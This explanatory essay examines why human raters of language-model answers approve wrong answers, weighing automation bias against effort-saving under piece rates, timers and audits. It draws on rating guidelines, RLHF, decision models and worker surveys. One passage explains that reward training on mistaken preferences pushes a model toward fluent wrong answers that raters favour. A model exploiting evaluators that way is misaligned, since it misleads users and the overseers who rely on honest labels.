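# Why Human Raters Accept Wrong AI Answers: Bias or a Sensible Saving of Effort

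## What raters do and two explanations for accepting wrong answers

AI developers pay human raters, usually through a contracting firm, to judge the output of language models. Developers use these judgments to train new models and evaluate existing ones. Raters often have no answer key, and they sometimes approve answers that read well but are wrong. One explanation is bias, meaning that people defer to a machine's output even when they are able to spot its errors. The other is that raters are saving effort, because checking takes time and work and they gain little from it.

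### One task from start to finish

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes the instructions for a set of about 40,000 rated tasks that the chipmaker NVIDIA built with more than 6,400 raters. In each task, the rater sees a conversation between a user and an assistant that ends with a request from the user, followed by two answers from different models.

The rater first decides whether the task is fit for rating. Requests for medical or legal advice and requests that depend on events after July 2024 are not, and flagging one ends the task. Otherwise the rater scores each answer from 1 to 5 on correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. A 5 for correctness means that nothing in the answer is false or misleading. The rater also ticks a box if the answer contains incorrect information. The rater then writes 50 to 250 words on the helpfulness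 of each answer, picks the better one ("slightly better", "better" or "much better"), and explains the choice in another 10 to 50 words. If both answers are very bad, the rater can declare that neither is valid. Many rating platforms run a timer throughout the task.

The conversations average about 2,600 characters and the answers about 1,700 each, so a typical task in English means reading roughly a thousand words before checking anything. Raters may use a search engine to check factual claims, but not another AI model. They must write justifications for their ratings, but are instructed to omit any links they used for fact-checking. The correctness scale also has no option for "I did not check". A rater who spent ten minutes with sources can therefore submit work that looks much the same as that of a rater who spent none.

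Raters can be right to prefer an answer that contains errors, because they are judging it only against the other answer. One of NVIDIA's examples concerns the winner of the 2024 European football championship. One answer has Spain winning on July 13 in Munich, and the other has England winning on July 14 in Berlin. Raters should prefer the first, even though its date and city are both wrong, because the user mainly wanted to know the winner.

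### From verdict to training signal

The usual route from verdicts to a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote model answers for the system to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine machine-written answers to the same prompt; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. From these pairs OpenAI trained a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt *x* and an answer *y* and returns a number *r(x, y)*. For a pair in which the rater preferred answer *y_w* to answer *y_l*, training reduces the quantity

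−log σ( *r(x, y_w)* − *r(x, y_l)* ),

where σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability between 0 and 1. Reinforcement learning then shifts the language model towards answers with high scores, with a penalty for straying too far from where it started.

The formula does not include whether an answer is true. If a rater prefers a polished wrong answer to a correct one, the quantity shrinks as the wrong answer's score rises, and the last stage of training pushes the language model to write more answers like it. A stray mistake among tens of thousands of comparisons does little harm, but if most raters err in the same direction, the model is trained to write the kind of wrong answers they prefer.

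Developers have since automated some of this work. In mathematics and competitive programming, a program can often check the answer, and the result can serve as the reward. Wang and colleagues argue that human feedback remains necessary where no such check exists, and they note that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists in 2025. As a result, raters probably see a larger share of answers that take a lot of effort to check.

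### Over-acceptance and disagreement

The rate of over-acceptance is the share of wrong answers that a rater marks as correct. Statisticians call this the false positive rate. In the invented counts below, a rater judges 100 answers, of which 80 are correct.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer is correct** | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| **Answer is wrong** | 12 (over-acceptance) | 8 (error caught) | 20 |

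The rate of over-acceptance is 12 out of 20, or 60 percent. The rater gave the right verdict on 84 of the 100 answers, but approving all 100 unread would have been right for 80. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of missed errors when most answers are right. The top row also matters, because a rater could reduce over-acceptance to zero by rejecting every answer.

Research on AI advice uses the same four cells. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) defines overreliance as how often people agree with an AI when it is incorrect. Raters are in a somewhat different situation, because their job is only to give a verdict, while people who take advice are trying to solve a problem of their own. Researchers studying a task like NVIDIA's also have to define "accepting". They might count a wrong answer as accepted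 when the rater leaves the box for incorrect information empty or, in a comparison, prefers the wrong answer to a correct one.

Disagreement between raters is a different quantity, and developers report it far more readily because measuring it requires no answer key. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, and they cite a similar figure for researchers who judged summaries in an earlier project. Some of the disagreement is a matter of taste, as when two people like different endings to a story. Agreement doesn't prove accuracy either, since two raters who both accept the same 12 wrong answers in the table agree perfectly about them.

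Quality control based on agreement can remove the evidence of an error. NVIDIA collected three to five verdicts on each task and kept the three closest to one another. For example, five raters might compare a fluent wrong answer with a plain correct one, on a scale where negative numbers favour the wrong answer and positive numbers the right one. Three miss the error and give −2, −2 and −1. The other two check the facts and give +2 and +3. The filter discards the two correct verdicts, averages the other three and rounds the result to −2. Wang and colleagues report very high agreement in the finished data (a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect) and credit the filtering for part of it, but this figure doesn't measure how often the majority was wrong.

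### The case for bias

Automation bias is a tendency to follow a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. In the strongest version of the bias view, people know enough to spot the error and would have answered correctly on their own, but they accept the machine's answer once they see it.

Researchers have studied tasks on which people and AI systems are about equally accurate, so deferring to the AI brings no general advantage. Reviewing this work, Vasconcelos and colleagues report that on the items the AI got wrong, people did worse with its help than they would have done alone. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms. People may anchor on the AI's answer and adjust too little, and the mere presence of an explanation may raise their trust whether or not the explanation is any good. Many of these accounts rest on dual process theory, which separates fast, automatic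 thinking from slow, deliberate thinking and attributes many errors to the fast kind. If that is the cause, better pay and longer deadlines should help only partly. Medicine offers a partial parallel, since not all diagnostic errors come from deferring to machines. Surveys cited in the same review put diagnostic error at 10 to 15 percent and attribute three quarters of it to cognitive factors, even though clinicians are trained and the stakes are high.

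### The case for effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues themselves argue the opposite, that overreliance is a strategic choice. In their view, people weigh the mental effort and time a task takes against what they gain by engaging with it, such as money, a sense of accomplishment, or avoiding a serious mistake. This weighing need not be conscious. For example, they say people seldom send their boss an email program's suggested reply when the message is important. If people deferred out of fixed habit, they would use the suggested reply however important the message was.

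The argument also accounts for why explanations of the AI's answer mostly failed to reduce overreliance in earlier experiments. In one, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. The explanation saved no work, so people had little reason to change their behaviour.

According to the strong form of the effort view, even a rater with perfectly sound judgement would let many errors pass. Checking takes time, and a piece rate, meaning pay per finished task, does not cover that time. Most answers in the queue are probably right, so most checks find no error. When a wrong answer slips through, the harm falls on the developer and later users, and the rater may never hear of it.

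Much of the dispute is over what it means to say that people "could have done better". The finding that people do worse with the AI than alone shows that they were able to do better, but not that doing so was effortless. They had to think the problem through when working alone, but could skip that work when an answer was already on the screen. Forcing people to think, for instance by making them wait before the AI's explanation appears, reduces overreliance, but both views can explain this. On the bias view, such measures interrupt an automatic response, whereas Vasconcelos and colleagues see them as changing the effort involved.

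### Satisficing

A rater who stops short of a full check need not have calculated anything. The economist Herbert Simon described a simpler procedure in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), which attacked the economists' picture of a person who knows every option, values every outcome and picks the best. In Simon's example, a person selling a house receives offers one at a time and must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. The seller sets an acceptable price, say $15,000, and takes the first offer above it. Simon called this threshold the aspiration level. It changes with experience, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are scarce. In 1956 Simon named this behaviour satisficing, which means stopping at an option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

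Simon explicitly distinguished satisficing from a careful weighing of effort against benefit. People generally do not know how much effort further search would take or what it would bring, so they cannot work out exactly how long to continue. A seller, for example, could compute the ideal acceptance price only with nearly complete information about all future offers. In practice, sellers start high and adjust as offers come in. Raters are in a similar position. They seldom know what share of their queue is wrong or how likely they are to find an error if they look, and both figures affect whether a check is worthwhile. They can instead use a working standard, such as "I read it through and nothing jarred". By Simon's rule, that standard should fall during a run of hard tasks, when full confidence is difficult to reach. It may then settle at a level that suits neither the rater nor anyone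 else, so an explanation based on saving effort still leaves room for real mistakes.

Jon Krosnick, who studies survey methods, applied the idea to questionnaires in 1991. To answer a survey question well, a respondent has to interpret it, search memory, combine what they recall and match the result to the available options. Some people do part of this work carelessly or with a bias, and others skip the search. They choose the first option that seems reasonable, agree with whatever the question asserts, or give every item in a list the same score. Krosnick argues that people satisfice more when the task is harder, and less when they are more able and motivated. *Satisficing*, a methods report from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes, adds that such answers can badly distort the correlations that researchers draw from a survey. Because the distortion isn't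 random, a larger sample would not remove it.

Rating resembles answering a survey. Approving an answer is a form of agreeing with an assertion, and a column of identical scores would look familiar to any survey researcher. But most attitude questions have no correct answer, so survey researchers usually have to infer satisficing from patterns in the replies. When raters judge factual answers, researchers can count the errors directly. Krosnick's account also blurs the line between the two explanations, because a biased search for evidence can be a way to save effort, as when a rater looks only for reasons to approve.

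### Three questions inside the word "rational"

Simon's later paper *From substantive to procedural rationality* tied the rationality of behaviour to the goals of the person who acts. Rating involves at least two parties with different goals, and a belief that may or may not be sound. For example, a rater who is paid per answer might have a queue in which 90 percent of the answers are correct. One answer, about chemistry, reads well and would take a quarter of an hour to check properly. The rater approves it unchecked, and it is wrong. Was it rational to approve it?

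Accepting a wrong answer was rational *for the rater* if it served the rater's interests, which include earnings, time and continued access to work. That depends on the pay, the time allowance and the chance that an audit of the rater's work exposes the error.

Whether accepting a wrong answer was rational *for the employer* depends on what the employer wants from the label. A developer that needs raters to find wrong answers loses out when they accept one. But the developer chose the terms of work, and may have decided that many cheap labels with some errors are worth more than a few expensive ones without errors. The purpose can also change within a single project. Ouyang and colleagues put helpfulness first when they collected training data, but asked raters in the final evaluations to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness. Approving a helpful answer with a false detail could therefore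 be acceptable in the training data but a mistake in the final evaluations.

The approval was rational *as a belief* if the rater's confidence matched the evidence. If the evidence supported a nine in ten chance that the answer was correct, a rater who believed that was rational even though the answer was wrong. A rater who felt certain because the prose was smooth was not, unless smooth prose is that reliable a sign of truth. Both raters could give the answer a 5 for correctness, so we can't tell from the score which of them gave it.

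These questions can have different answers. A rater with a well-founded belief may keep approving errors, which benefits the rater but harms the employer. Another may trust the machine far too much and skip a check that would have been worth the effort even for them. A third may also trust the machine too much, but work under terms so poor that no check would be worth the effort anyway. This rater would approve the same answers as a colleague who had the odds exactly right. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to ask how confident each of them was, or change the terms and see who starts to check.

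## When checking an answer is worth the rater's time

Suppose a rater has skimmed an answer and noticed nothing wrong. The rater can approve it now or check it first. Which choice pays better depends on five quantities:

- *p*, the base rate, or share of answers in the queue that are correct
- *d*, the detection rate, or chance that a check of a wrong answer finds the error
- *g*, what the rater gains from a right verdict
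- *b*, what the rater loses from a wrong one
- *c*, the verification cost, which covers time, effort and lost earnings

A rater who approves unchecked gains *g* with probability *p* and loses *b* otherwise. On average, that is worth

*pg* − (1 − *p*)*b*.

A rater who checks still gains *g* whenever the answer is correct, provided that checking never leads them to reject a correct answer. If the answer is wrong, they either find the error and gain *g* or miss it and lose *b*. They pay *c* in every case, so checking is worth

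*pg* + (1 − *p*)[*dg* − (1 − *d*)*b*] − *c*.

Subtracting the first expression from the second shows that checking pays when

(1 − *p*) × *d* × (*g* + *b*) > *c*.

The product of the first two terms is the chance that a check finds an error. The stake is *g* + *b* because catching an error both earns the gain and avoids the loss. Checking a correct answer takes time without changing the verdict.

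The gain and the loss can include pride in the work or worry about harming a user. But a piece rate usually pays the same for a right verdict as for a wrong one. If the rater cares only about money, *g* is then zero, and *b* is the penalty for an error multiplied by the chance that an audit exposes it.

### A worked example

Suppose a task pays $1 and takes three minutes to skim. A real check adds nine minutes, in which the rater could have skimmed three more tasks, so it costs $3. If 90 percent of the AI's answers are correct and a check finds 80 percent of errors, the chance that a check turns up an error is 0.1 × 0.8, or 8 percent. Checking therefore loses money unless a missed error costs the rater more than $37.50 ($3 divided by 0.08). If the employer audits only 5 percent of tasks, the penalty for a missed error found in an audit has to be twenty times as large, or $750.

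| Check and queue | Penalty needed if every task is audited | Penalty needed if 5% are audited |
|---|---|---|
| Nine-minute check, 90% correct | $37.50 | $750 |
| One-minute check, 90% correct | $4.17 | $83 |
| Nine-minute check, 50% correct | $7.50 | $150 |
| Nine-minute check, 99% correct | $375 | $7,500 |

At $20 an hour, $750 is 37.5 hours of work. An employer could hardly fine a rater that much over a $1 task, but removing the rater from the project might cost them as much if they had weeks of work left and no equally good job to move to.

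The second row assumes that the quick check finds as many errors as the long one. If it found only 30 percent, the two penalties would be about $11 and $222. The last row shows that as models improve and errors become rarer, each check is less likely to find one, so the penalty needed to justify it rises tenfold.

The $3 in lost earnings also depends on another task being available. If the queue is empty, the rater gives up only effort and whatever else they would have done with the nine minutes. A rater who skims answers in a busy week might therefore sensibly check them when work is slow.

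The developer may have more at stake than the rater. If a wrong label costs the developer $50, a check is worth 8 percent of that, or $4, which is more than the $3 it costs the rater. Both would gain if the developer paid for the extra nine minutes. But a checked task can look much like an unchecked one, so the developer would struggle to tell whether the rater had done the check.

### Accepting an answer one could have beaten

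Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, derived a related rule for people who see an AI's suggestion and must either accept it or solve the problem themselves. Let *P_AI* be the chance that the AI is right, *P_H* the person's chance of being right alone, and *e* the cost of the effort. Accepting is worth *P_AI* × *g* − (1 − *P_AI*) × *b*. Solving is worth *P_H* × *g* − (1 − *P_H*) × *b* − *e*. Accepting is therefore at least as good when

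*P_AI* ≥ *P_H* − *e* / (*g* + *b*).

For example, suppose *g* + *b* is $1 and the effort of solving the problem costs 20 cents. The person would be right 85 percent of the time and the AI 70 percent. Solving the problem alone adds 15 percentage points of accuracy, worth 15 cents. That is less than the 20 cents of effort, so the person accepts the AI's answer.

Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance, by which they mean accepting the AI's answer when one's own judgement would have done better. Vasconcelos and colleagues use the word differently. The person in the example overrelies on the AI despite knowing both success rates exactly and weighing them correctly. Higher stakes shrink the gap between the two thresholds, but it disappears only when effort is no burden. Accepting the answer was still rational for the person, who has to make the effort, but not for an employer who looks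 only at accuracy.

The checking rule for raters is a special case of this one. A rater who checks reaches the right verdict with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*d*. Substituting this for *P_H*, with *p* as the AI's chance of being right and *c* as the effort, gives the checking rule.

Holstein and colleagues also worked out a bonus that cancels the effect. It equals *e* / *P_H*, about 24 cents in the example, and goes only to people who solve the problem themselves and get it right. In their experiment with 180 people, bonuses reduced reliance on the AI, but accuracy improved only when the bonus was well targeted. An employer of raters could pay such a bonus only where it knows the correct answer. Effort and ability are also hard to observe and vary between people, as Holstein and colleagues acknowledge.

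### Choosing how much to learn

Both rules treat checking as all-or-nothing, with a fixed amount of effort. In practice, a rater can choose how many claims to look up and when to stop. Rational inattention is an economic theory of that choice. Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, modelled a person as a communication channel with limited capacity, so the person's actions can respond only to the information that gets through.

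Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, a review of the field, set out the standard version. A person starts with a belief, decides what to find out, pays for the information, and then takes the action that looks best. The price is proportional to how much the information is expected to reduce uncertainty, measured by entropy. For a yes-or-no question with probability *p* of "yes", entropy is

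−*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log(1 − *p*),

which is highest at even odds and zero when the answer is certain. People in this model make mistakes, but they choose which mistakes to guard against. They learn more when the stakes rise or information gets cheaper.

The review gives the example of an employer who must accept or reject a job applicant. The employer rarely rejects an excellent candidate or hires a terrible one, and mostly makes mistakes on borderline cases, where they do little harm. If applicants are usually good enough, the employer accepts without reading the application.

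Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, in *Human and Machine*, give the exact point at which this happens when there are two possible states and two possible decisions. Let a right decision be worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and let λ be the price of a unit of information. The person accepts without looking once their belief that the answer is correct reaches

e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1).

If λ is 0.5, the threshold is 88 percent. Doubling λ, the effort each unit of information takes, lowers the threshold to 73 percent, and halving it raises the threshold to 98 percent.

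In this model, a rater who checks an answer stops once they are 88 percent sure, whether they started at 50 or 80 percent. In either case, 12 percent of the answers they accept are wrong. But over-acceptance, the share of wrong answers that get accepted, depends on how much of the queue is correct. According to the formulas of Boyacı and colleagues, it is 12 percent when half the queue is correct, 53 percent when 80 percent is correct, and 100 percent once more than 88 percent is correct. A rater who applies the same standard of confidence in two projects could therefore look careful in one and negligent in the other.

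Maćkowiak and colleagues suspect that the theory works best for repetitive decisions with plenty of information available, and rating fits that description. They don't claim that people solve the equations. Someone may work out a good strategy once and reuse it, or arrive at it through experience. But raters often get little feedback on their errors, so experience may teach them slowly. In this theory, an incorrect starting belief does extra harm because it also misdirects attention. Another objection is that a theory with an unobserved cost of attention can be made to fit almost any behaviour.

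A more specific problem is that the theory assumes the effort of getting information depends on how much information there is. *Rational Inattention* (Sims, 2006) distinguishes information that people have in front of them but do not absorb from information that they can get only by laborious investigation. Stepping outside to see whether it is raining and running a clinical trial can each settle an even-odds question, and so yield the same amount of information, but the trial takes far more effort. Reading an answer closely is a way of absorbing the first kind of information. Tracing a citation or running a program is closer to gathering the second, so the 88 percent threshold should not be taken literally for those checks.

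Even for close reading, entropy may be the wrong measure of effort. Maćkowiak and colleagues discuss experiments in which people judged numbers of balls on a screen. Telling 49 from 51 is much harder than telling 10 from 90, although the two tasks are equally hard when measured by entropy. Likewise, a rater would presumably find a date wrong by a year harder to spot than one wrong by a century.

### Help that changes how hard people look

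A developer might try to make checking easier by giving raters a tool that flags errors. But *Human and Machine*, a paper on such help, found that machine input can increase certain kinds of error, as well as the time and effort a decision takes, according to a summary from the business school where two of the paper's three authors work (ESMT Berlin, 2023).

This happens because an answer without a warning is more likely to be correct. Suppose a queue holds 1,000 answers, half of them wrong, and λ is again 0.5. A tool correctly flags 375 of the wrong answers. The remaining 625 are now 80 percent correct, so the rater examines them less closely. The formulas of Boyacı and colleagues imply that the number of wrong answers accepted rises from about 60 to 67, while the number of correct answers rejected falls from about 60 to 8. Total errors drop by more than a third, which is an improvement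 for a developer who cares equally about both errors. For a developer who mainly wants to catch wrong answers, the tool makes things slightly worse.

Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, examined how general the overall improvement is. In their model, a person receives free advice from an AI, updates their belief correctly, decides how much more to learn, and then acts. They distinguished the quality of the final decision from its net value, which subtracts the cost of learning. They proved that if there are only two possible states, such as "correct" and "wrong", advice never lowers the average quality of the decision, measured by the decision maker's own payoffs.

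With three possible patient states, accurate AI help can lower the quality of a doctor's decisions. In the paper's example, 10 percent of patients are severely ill and gain 3 from a treatment, 30 percent are mildly ill and gain 1, and the remaining 60 percent lose 3. Without AI, the doctor runs some tests, and the decisions are worth 0.364 per patient before the cost of testing. If an AI identifies every severe case, the doctor treats only those patients. Among the rest, harm is twice as likely as benefit, and the possible gain is too small to justify testing. Decision quality falls to 0.300, a loss of 17.6 percent. The doctor is still better off, because eliminating the cost of testing raises net value from 0.120 to 0.300.

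A second example has three very important categories and one routine one. The advice makes the routine category look likely enough that the person shifts some attention to it from the important ones, but the loss is only about 0.6 percent. Chen and colleagues also show that making advice easier to interpret can lower decision quality, again because people who absorb the advice may stop examining the evidence themselves.

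A verdict of "correct" or "wrong" has two states, so the reassuring theorem applies to it if the rater knows how reliable the tool is and shares the developer's priorities. Many rating tasks involve more than a choice between two verdicts. If a tool caught every invented citation, for example, raters might stop looking for the smaller factual errors they used to find along the way.

### Why small differences can end checking altogether

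Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, modelled workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and verify the result. A worker who finds an error redoes the task. More effort spent on verification finds more errors, but with diminishing returns. In the notation used above, the benefit of verifying, net of its cost, is

(1 − *p*) × *d* × [(*g* + *b*) × *w* − *r*] − *c*,

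where *w* is the chance that the worker succeeds when redoing the task and *r* is the cost of doing so. If redoing always works and costs nothing, this is the checking rule. Otherwise, verification is worth less, because finding an error creates more work. A rater who only has to tick a box is close to the simple case. One who must document each error or write a corrected answer has a further reason not to find any.

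Huang and colleagues show that a small difference in verification skill can determine whether a worker verifies the AI's output or hands over everything unchecked. Each worker chooses whichever option is worth even slightly more to them, without regard to the employer's interests. As a result, access to AI can make good verifiers more valuable to an employer and poor ones less valuable, even when nobody is biased.

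A more accurate AI can even leave more errors in the final work. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a wrong verdict costs the rater $50, and that a check costs $3 and finds 80 percent of errors. When 90 percent of answers are correct, a check is worth $4, so under the checking rule the rater checks everything, and 2 wrong answers in every 100 get through. When the model improves to 95 percent, a check is worth only $2, so the rater stops checking, and 5 in every 100 get through.

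In the basic model, workers know how good the AI is and have enough time. Huang and colleagues relaxed both assumptions. Workers who overestimated the AI delegated too much over a wider range of skill, and tight time limits could rule out careful verification.

Huang and colleagues showed how real data could supply the model's inputs, using the records of one clinician who diagnosed 38 cases both with and without AI. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7 percent of cases without AI and 39.5 percent with it, and took about a third less time with AI. This matches the pattern the theory describes, but the difference in accuracy is only two cases. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as a demonstration of method, not a test of the theory.

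### When people see others skip the check

So far, each person has decided alone. In *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, Biswas (2026) simulated 400 people who can learn how good an AI is from their neighbours in a network as well as from their own experience. Each person repeatedly chooses to solve a task without the AI, accept its answer, or verify it. Only verification shows them how good the AI really is, while accepting answers unchecked leaves them with a vaguer and more favourable impression.

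Sharing experiences made people's trust in the AI more alike but barely changed its average level. Biswas also tested a social influence that made unchecked use more attractive as more of a person's neighbours did it. As this influence increased from zero to its strongest setting, the share of choices that involved verification fell from 29 percent to 0.2 percent, and overreliance rose from 0.30 to 0.52. Overreliance is the average severity, across all tasks, of the AI errors that people accept unchecked, where a wrong answer counts as 1 and a partly right one as 0.5.

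Even ideal behaviour doesn't bring this measure to zero. Biswas gives the example of an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, partly right 10 percent and wrong 10 percent. If accepting its answers is the best available choice, a perfectly informed person who always accepts still scores 0.15. Biswas therefore relies mainly on regret, the payoff people lose by not making the best choice. Regret in this example is zero.

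Biswas then compared remedies on hard tasks with a poor AI, in a population that initially verified only 4 percent of the time. Making other people's verification visible raised the rate to 100 percent, and weakening social influence raised it to 17 percent. Cutting the effort of verification by three quarters raised it only to 12 percent and did not reduce regret, because everyone could still see their neighbours skipping the check.

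This comparison depends heavily on the strengths that Biswas chose for each remedy, so it may not count against making checks easier. Biswas gave visible verification a much stronger influence than the unchecked use it was competing with, and at weaker settings the recovery was only partial. In this same setting, the effort of verification influenced overreliance more than any other input Biswas tested. The simulation isn't fitted to data, and Biswas offers its results as hypotheses about the direction of effects. For raters, the social effect would also depend on whether they can see how others work. Someone who rates alone at home may have little idea how many colleagues check their answers.

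## Time limits and pay in rating work

Developers publish little about raters' pay and working conditions, and non-disclosure agreements discourage many raters from talking. Most of the available figures come from leaked instructions, interviews and a union survey. They are rough, but they provide real values for several variables in the checking rule, especially the verification cost.

### What Google asked for in 2023

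In *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) reported for Bloomberg that the people rating the chatbot's answers worked for outside firms such as Appen and Accenture. Some earned as little as $14 an hour, and some tasks had a three-minute deadline. Raters without special expertise judged answers about medication doses and state laws.

Under the guidelines, raters had to make sure that answers contained nothing inaccurate or misleading, but only based on what they already knew or a quick web search. For judging helpfulness, the instruction was "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check". One sample answer to "Who is Michael Jackson?" dated the film *Moonwalker* to 1983 instead of 1988. The guidelines described this as a minor error for that question.

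A researcher who later checked the ratings against the facts might count approval of the *Moonwalker* answer as over-acceptance, even though a rater who approved it had followed the instructions. Error rates from real rating projects are therefore hard to interpret without seeing the instructions.

Google told Bloomberg that it had several other ways to improve accuracy, that some of the workers may have been rating tone or presentation, and that the ratings did not directly affect its models' output. It also said its suppliers, as the employers, set pay and hours. Ed Stackhouse, an Appen rater who had warned Congress that the pace of work could make the chatbot dangerous, said an automated system flagged people for taking too long. Google disputed this. The raters said they did not know where their feedback went. That probably weakens one motive for checking, because it is hard for raters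 to worry about harming users when they don't know whether their ratings will ever affect them.

### Wages, allowances and penalties in 2025

Broader figures come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the advocacy group TechEquity and the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 US data workers, including raters, content moderators and writers, and interviewed 15 of them.

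The median wage was $15 an hour and the median week had 29 paid hours, which comes to $435 a week. Part-time employees reported a median of $14.60 an hour, while full-time employees and independent contractors reported about $21. Sixty-nine percent of respondents had to meet "average estimated times", the time allowances that vendors set for each kind of task. More than half of them said the allowances were often too short to do the task accurately.

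A time limit based on the average task time will be too short for many tasks, even if the estimate is right, and those are likely to include the ones that need the most checking. If a vendor recalculates the average from raters' own times, raters who rush to meet the limit will also shorten it for everyone else. As one contractor described it, raters then know that their colleagues are under the same pressure, but not whether they themselves are working faster or slower than the others.

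Raters can also skip a task or pass it to someone else, an option the checking rule leaves out. More than 60 percent of respondents said they had done so because the time allowance was too short, and a third did so frequently every week. Skipping prevents over-acceptance by that rater, although the next person may face the same timer. According to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Google had encouraged raters to skip specialised answers they lacked the expertise to judge, but in late 2024 it began encouraging them to rate the parts they understood. That would lower the detection rate, because the error may be in a part they don't understand.

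Some vendors also seem to have shortened checks in ways that make them less reliable. Andrew Lauzon, a rater at the contractor GlobalLogic and a member of the union, said managers told raters to ask Gemini, Google's AI model, when they didn't know something, so that they could finish in five minutes instead of researching for an hour. This saves time, but raters probably catch fewer mistakes, since a model may repeat the mistake they are supposed to catch.

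Of the respondents, 31 percent had been suspended, and 88 percent of those were not paid during the suspension. Two weeks without pay would cost the median respondent $870, more than the $750 penalty that made a nine-minute check worthwhile in the earlier example with 5 percent audits. But this would make the check worthwhile only if the rater expected a suspension that long for a single error found in an audit. Only 14 percent thought their employer had made it completely clear how to stay in good standing, so most raters could hardly estimate what an error would cost them.

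Slowness is easier to detect than mistakes because a timer records every task, while an audit usually covers only some. One worker recalled a project manager saying that raters would lose their jobs unless they got their times down. Raters who expect a penalty for slowness have more reason not to check an answer, and that penalty is more certain than the one for approving a wrong answer. A vendor could therefore push raters towards speed even if it threatened equally severe penalties for both.

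### What a union-run survey can establish

The survey cannot show how common these conditions are. The union tested its questions on its own members, then posted the survey on social media and circulated it through worker networks. The invitation, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, said the findings would support organisations "working to build worker power". Workers with grievances had more reason to respond than contented ones. The sample is also small. An organiser quoted by The Nation (2025) estimated that Google alone might rely on as many as 12,000 AI workers through its contractors. A larger sample recruited the same way would reduce random error but would still be biased towards workers with grievances.

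The survey is better evidence that tight timers and unpaid overruns exist, since its respondents worked for 28 vendors and people at different companies described these conditions independently. The wages are also consistent with what Alba reported two years earlier. The answers about time allowances show that many raters feel forced to choose between speed and accuracy, but not how many wrong answers they accept as a result, because nobody compared their ratings with an answer key.

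Many respondents also valued working from home at hours they chose, and wanted to keep their jobs if pay and conditions improved. A third of respondents reported a disability, and some said they could not do conventional work. Losing access to rating work is a heavier penalty for them than you would expect from the hourly wage.

### How the form of pay changes the price of a check

Under a true piece rate, checking an answer takes time away from the next task. Many raters work under other terms. About four in five survey respondents were employees, and the survey recorded their pay as an hourly wage. In principle, raters paid by the hour earn the same hourly amount whether they check slowly or skim.

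A timer can turn an hourly wage into something close to a piece rate. A worker at the vendor Telus described a five-minute allowance for reviewing a video, even one that was hours long. Someone who took ten minutes would be paid for five. Raters lose almost no pay by checking within the allowance, but any time beyond it is unpaid.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a rater earns $15 an hour, or 25 cents a minute. Skimming an answer takes three minutes, properly checking it takes another nine, and the time allowance is five minutes. The piece rate is $1.25 per task, equal to five minutes' pay at the hourly wage. The table shows how much a rater loses over 12 minutes by checking one answer instead of skimming it and moving on.

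| Form of pay | More tasks waiting | No more tasks, waiting unpaid |
|---|---|---|
| $1.25 per task | Loses $3.75 | Loses nothing |
| $15 an hour, up to five minutes per task | Loses $1.75 | Gains $0.50 |
| $15 an hour for all time on task | Loses nothing | Gains $2.25 |

If checking has an 8 percent chance of finding an error, as in the earlier example, it is worth losing $3.75 to check only when at least about $47 depends on the verdict. With the capped hourly wage, that threshold is about $22. With the uncapped wage, the rater loses no earnings by checking, so the only drawback is the effort.

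A former worker on the platform Outlier described tasks that expired after one hour and paid nothing if unfinished. A rater who is 50 minutes into such a task at $15 an hour has $12.50 at risk. If one more check carries a 10 percent chance of running over, that risk adds an average of $1.25 to the cost of the check. Raters therefore have the most reason to stop checking near the end of long tasks, though these may be the tasks where checking matters most.

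Developers also hire specialists. If a specialist earns an hourly wage with no time limit per task, the main burden of checking an answer is the effort it takes. A high wage also gives the specialist more to lose if dismissed for poor work. Specialists should also catch a larger share of wrong answers, but only if the vendor assigns tasks that require their knowledge. One respondent with a PhD said the employer had recruited experts in particular areas of biology, then gave them the same tasks as people without advanced degrees. Only 13 percent of respondents said they never received tasks for which they lacked adequate training.

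Independent contractors do not always earn expert pay. Those in the survey earned a median wage of about $21, the same as full-time employees, but had no legal right to a minimum wage or overtime pay. Vendors can also combine hourly pay with a time limit. A contractor whose task expires after an hour has the security of an hourly wage for most of that time, but faces a piece worker's risk as the deadline nears.

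### Unpaid waiting

Many raters spend part of the week waiting for tasks. In the survey, 85 percent had to be on call when no tasks were available. Two thirds waited at least three hours a week and 26 percent waited more than eight, but only 30 percent were paid for this time. The problem also exists outside the United States. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* cites a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who averaged 22.7 hours a week on their platform, 7.8 of them unpaid.

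Unpaid waiting lowers the real wage. Someone with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours earns $11.76 for each hour at the computer. The cost of a slow check, however, depends on what the rater would otherwise earn in the next nine minutes. The weekly average is a poor guide to that, so a lower average doesn't necessarily mean the check costs less.

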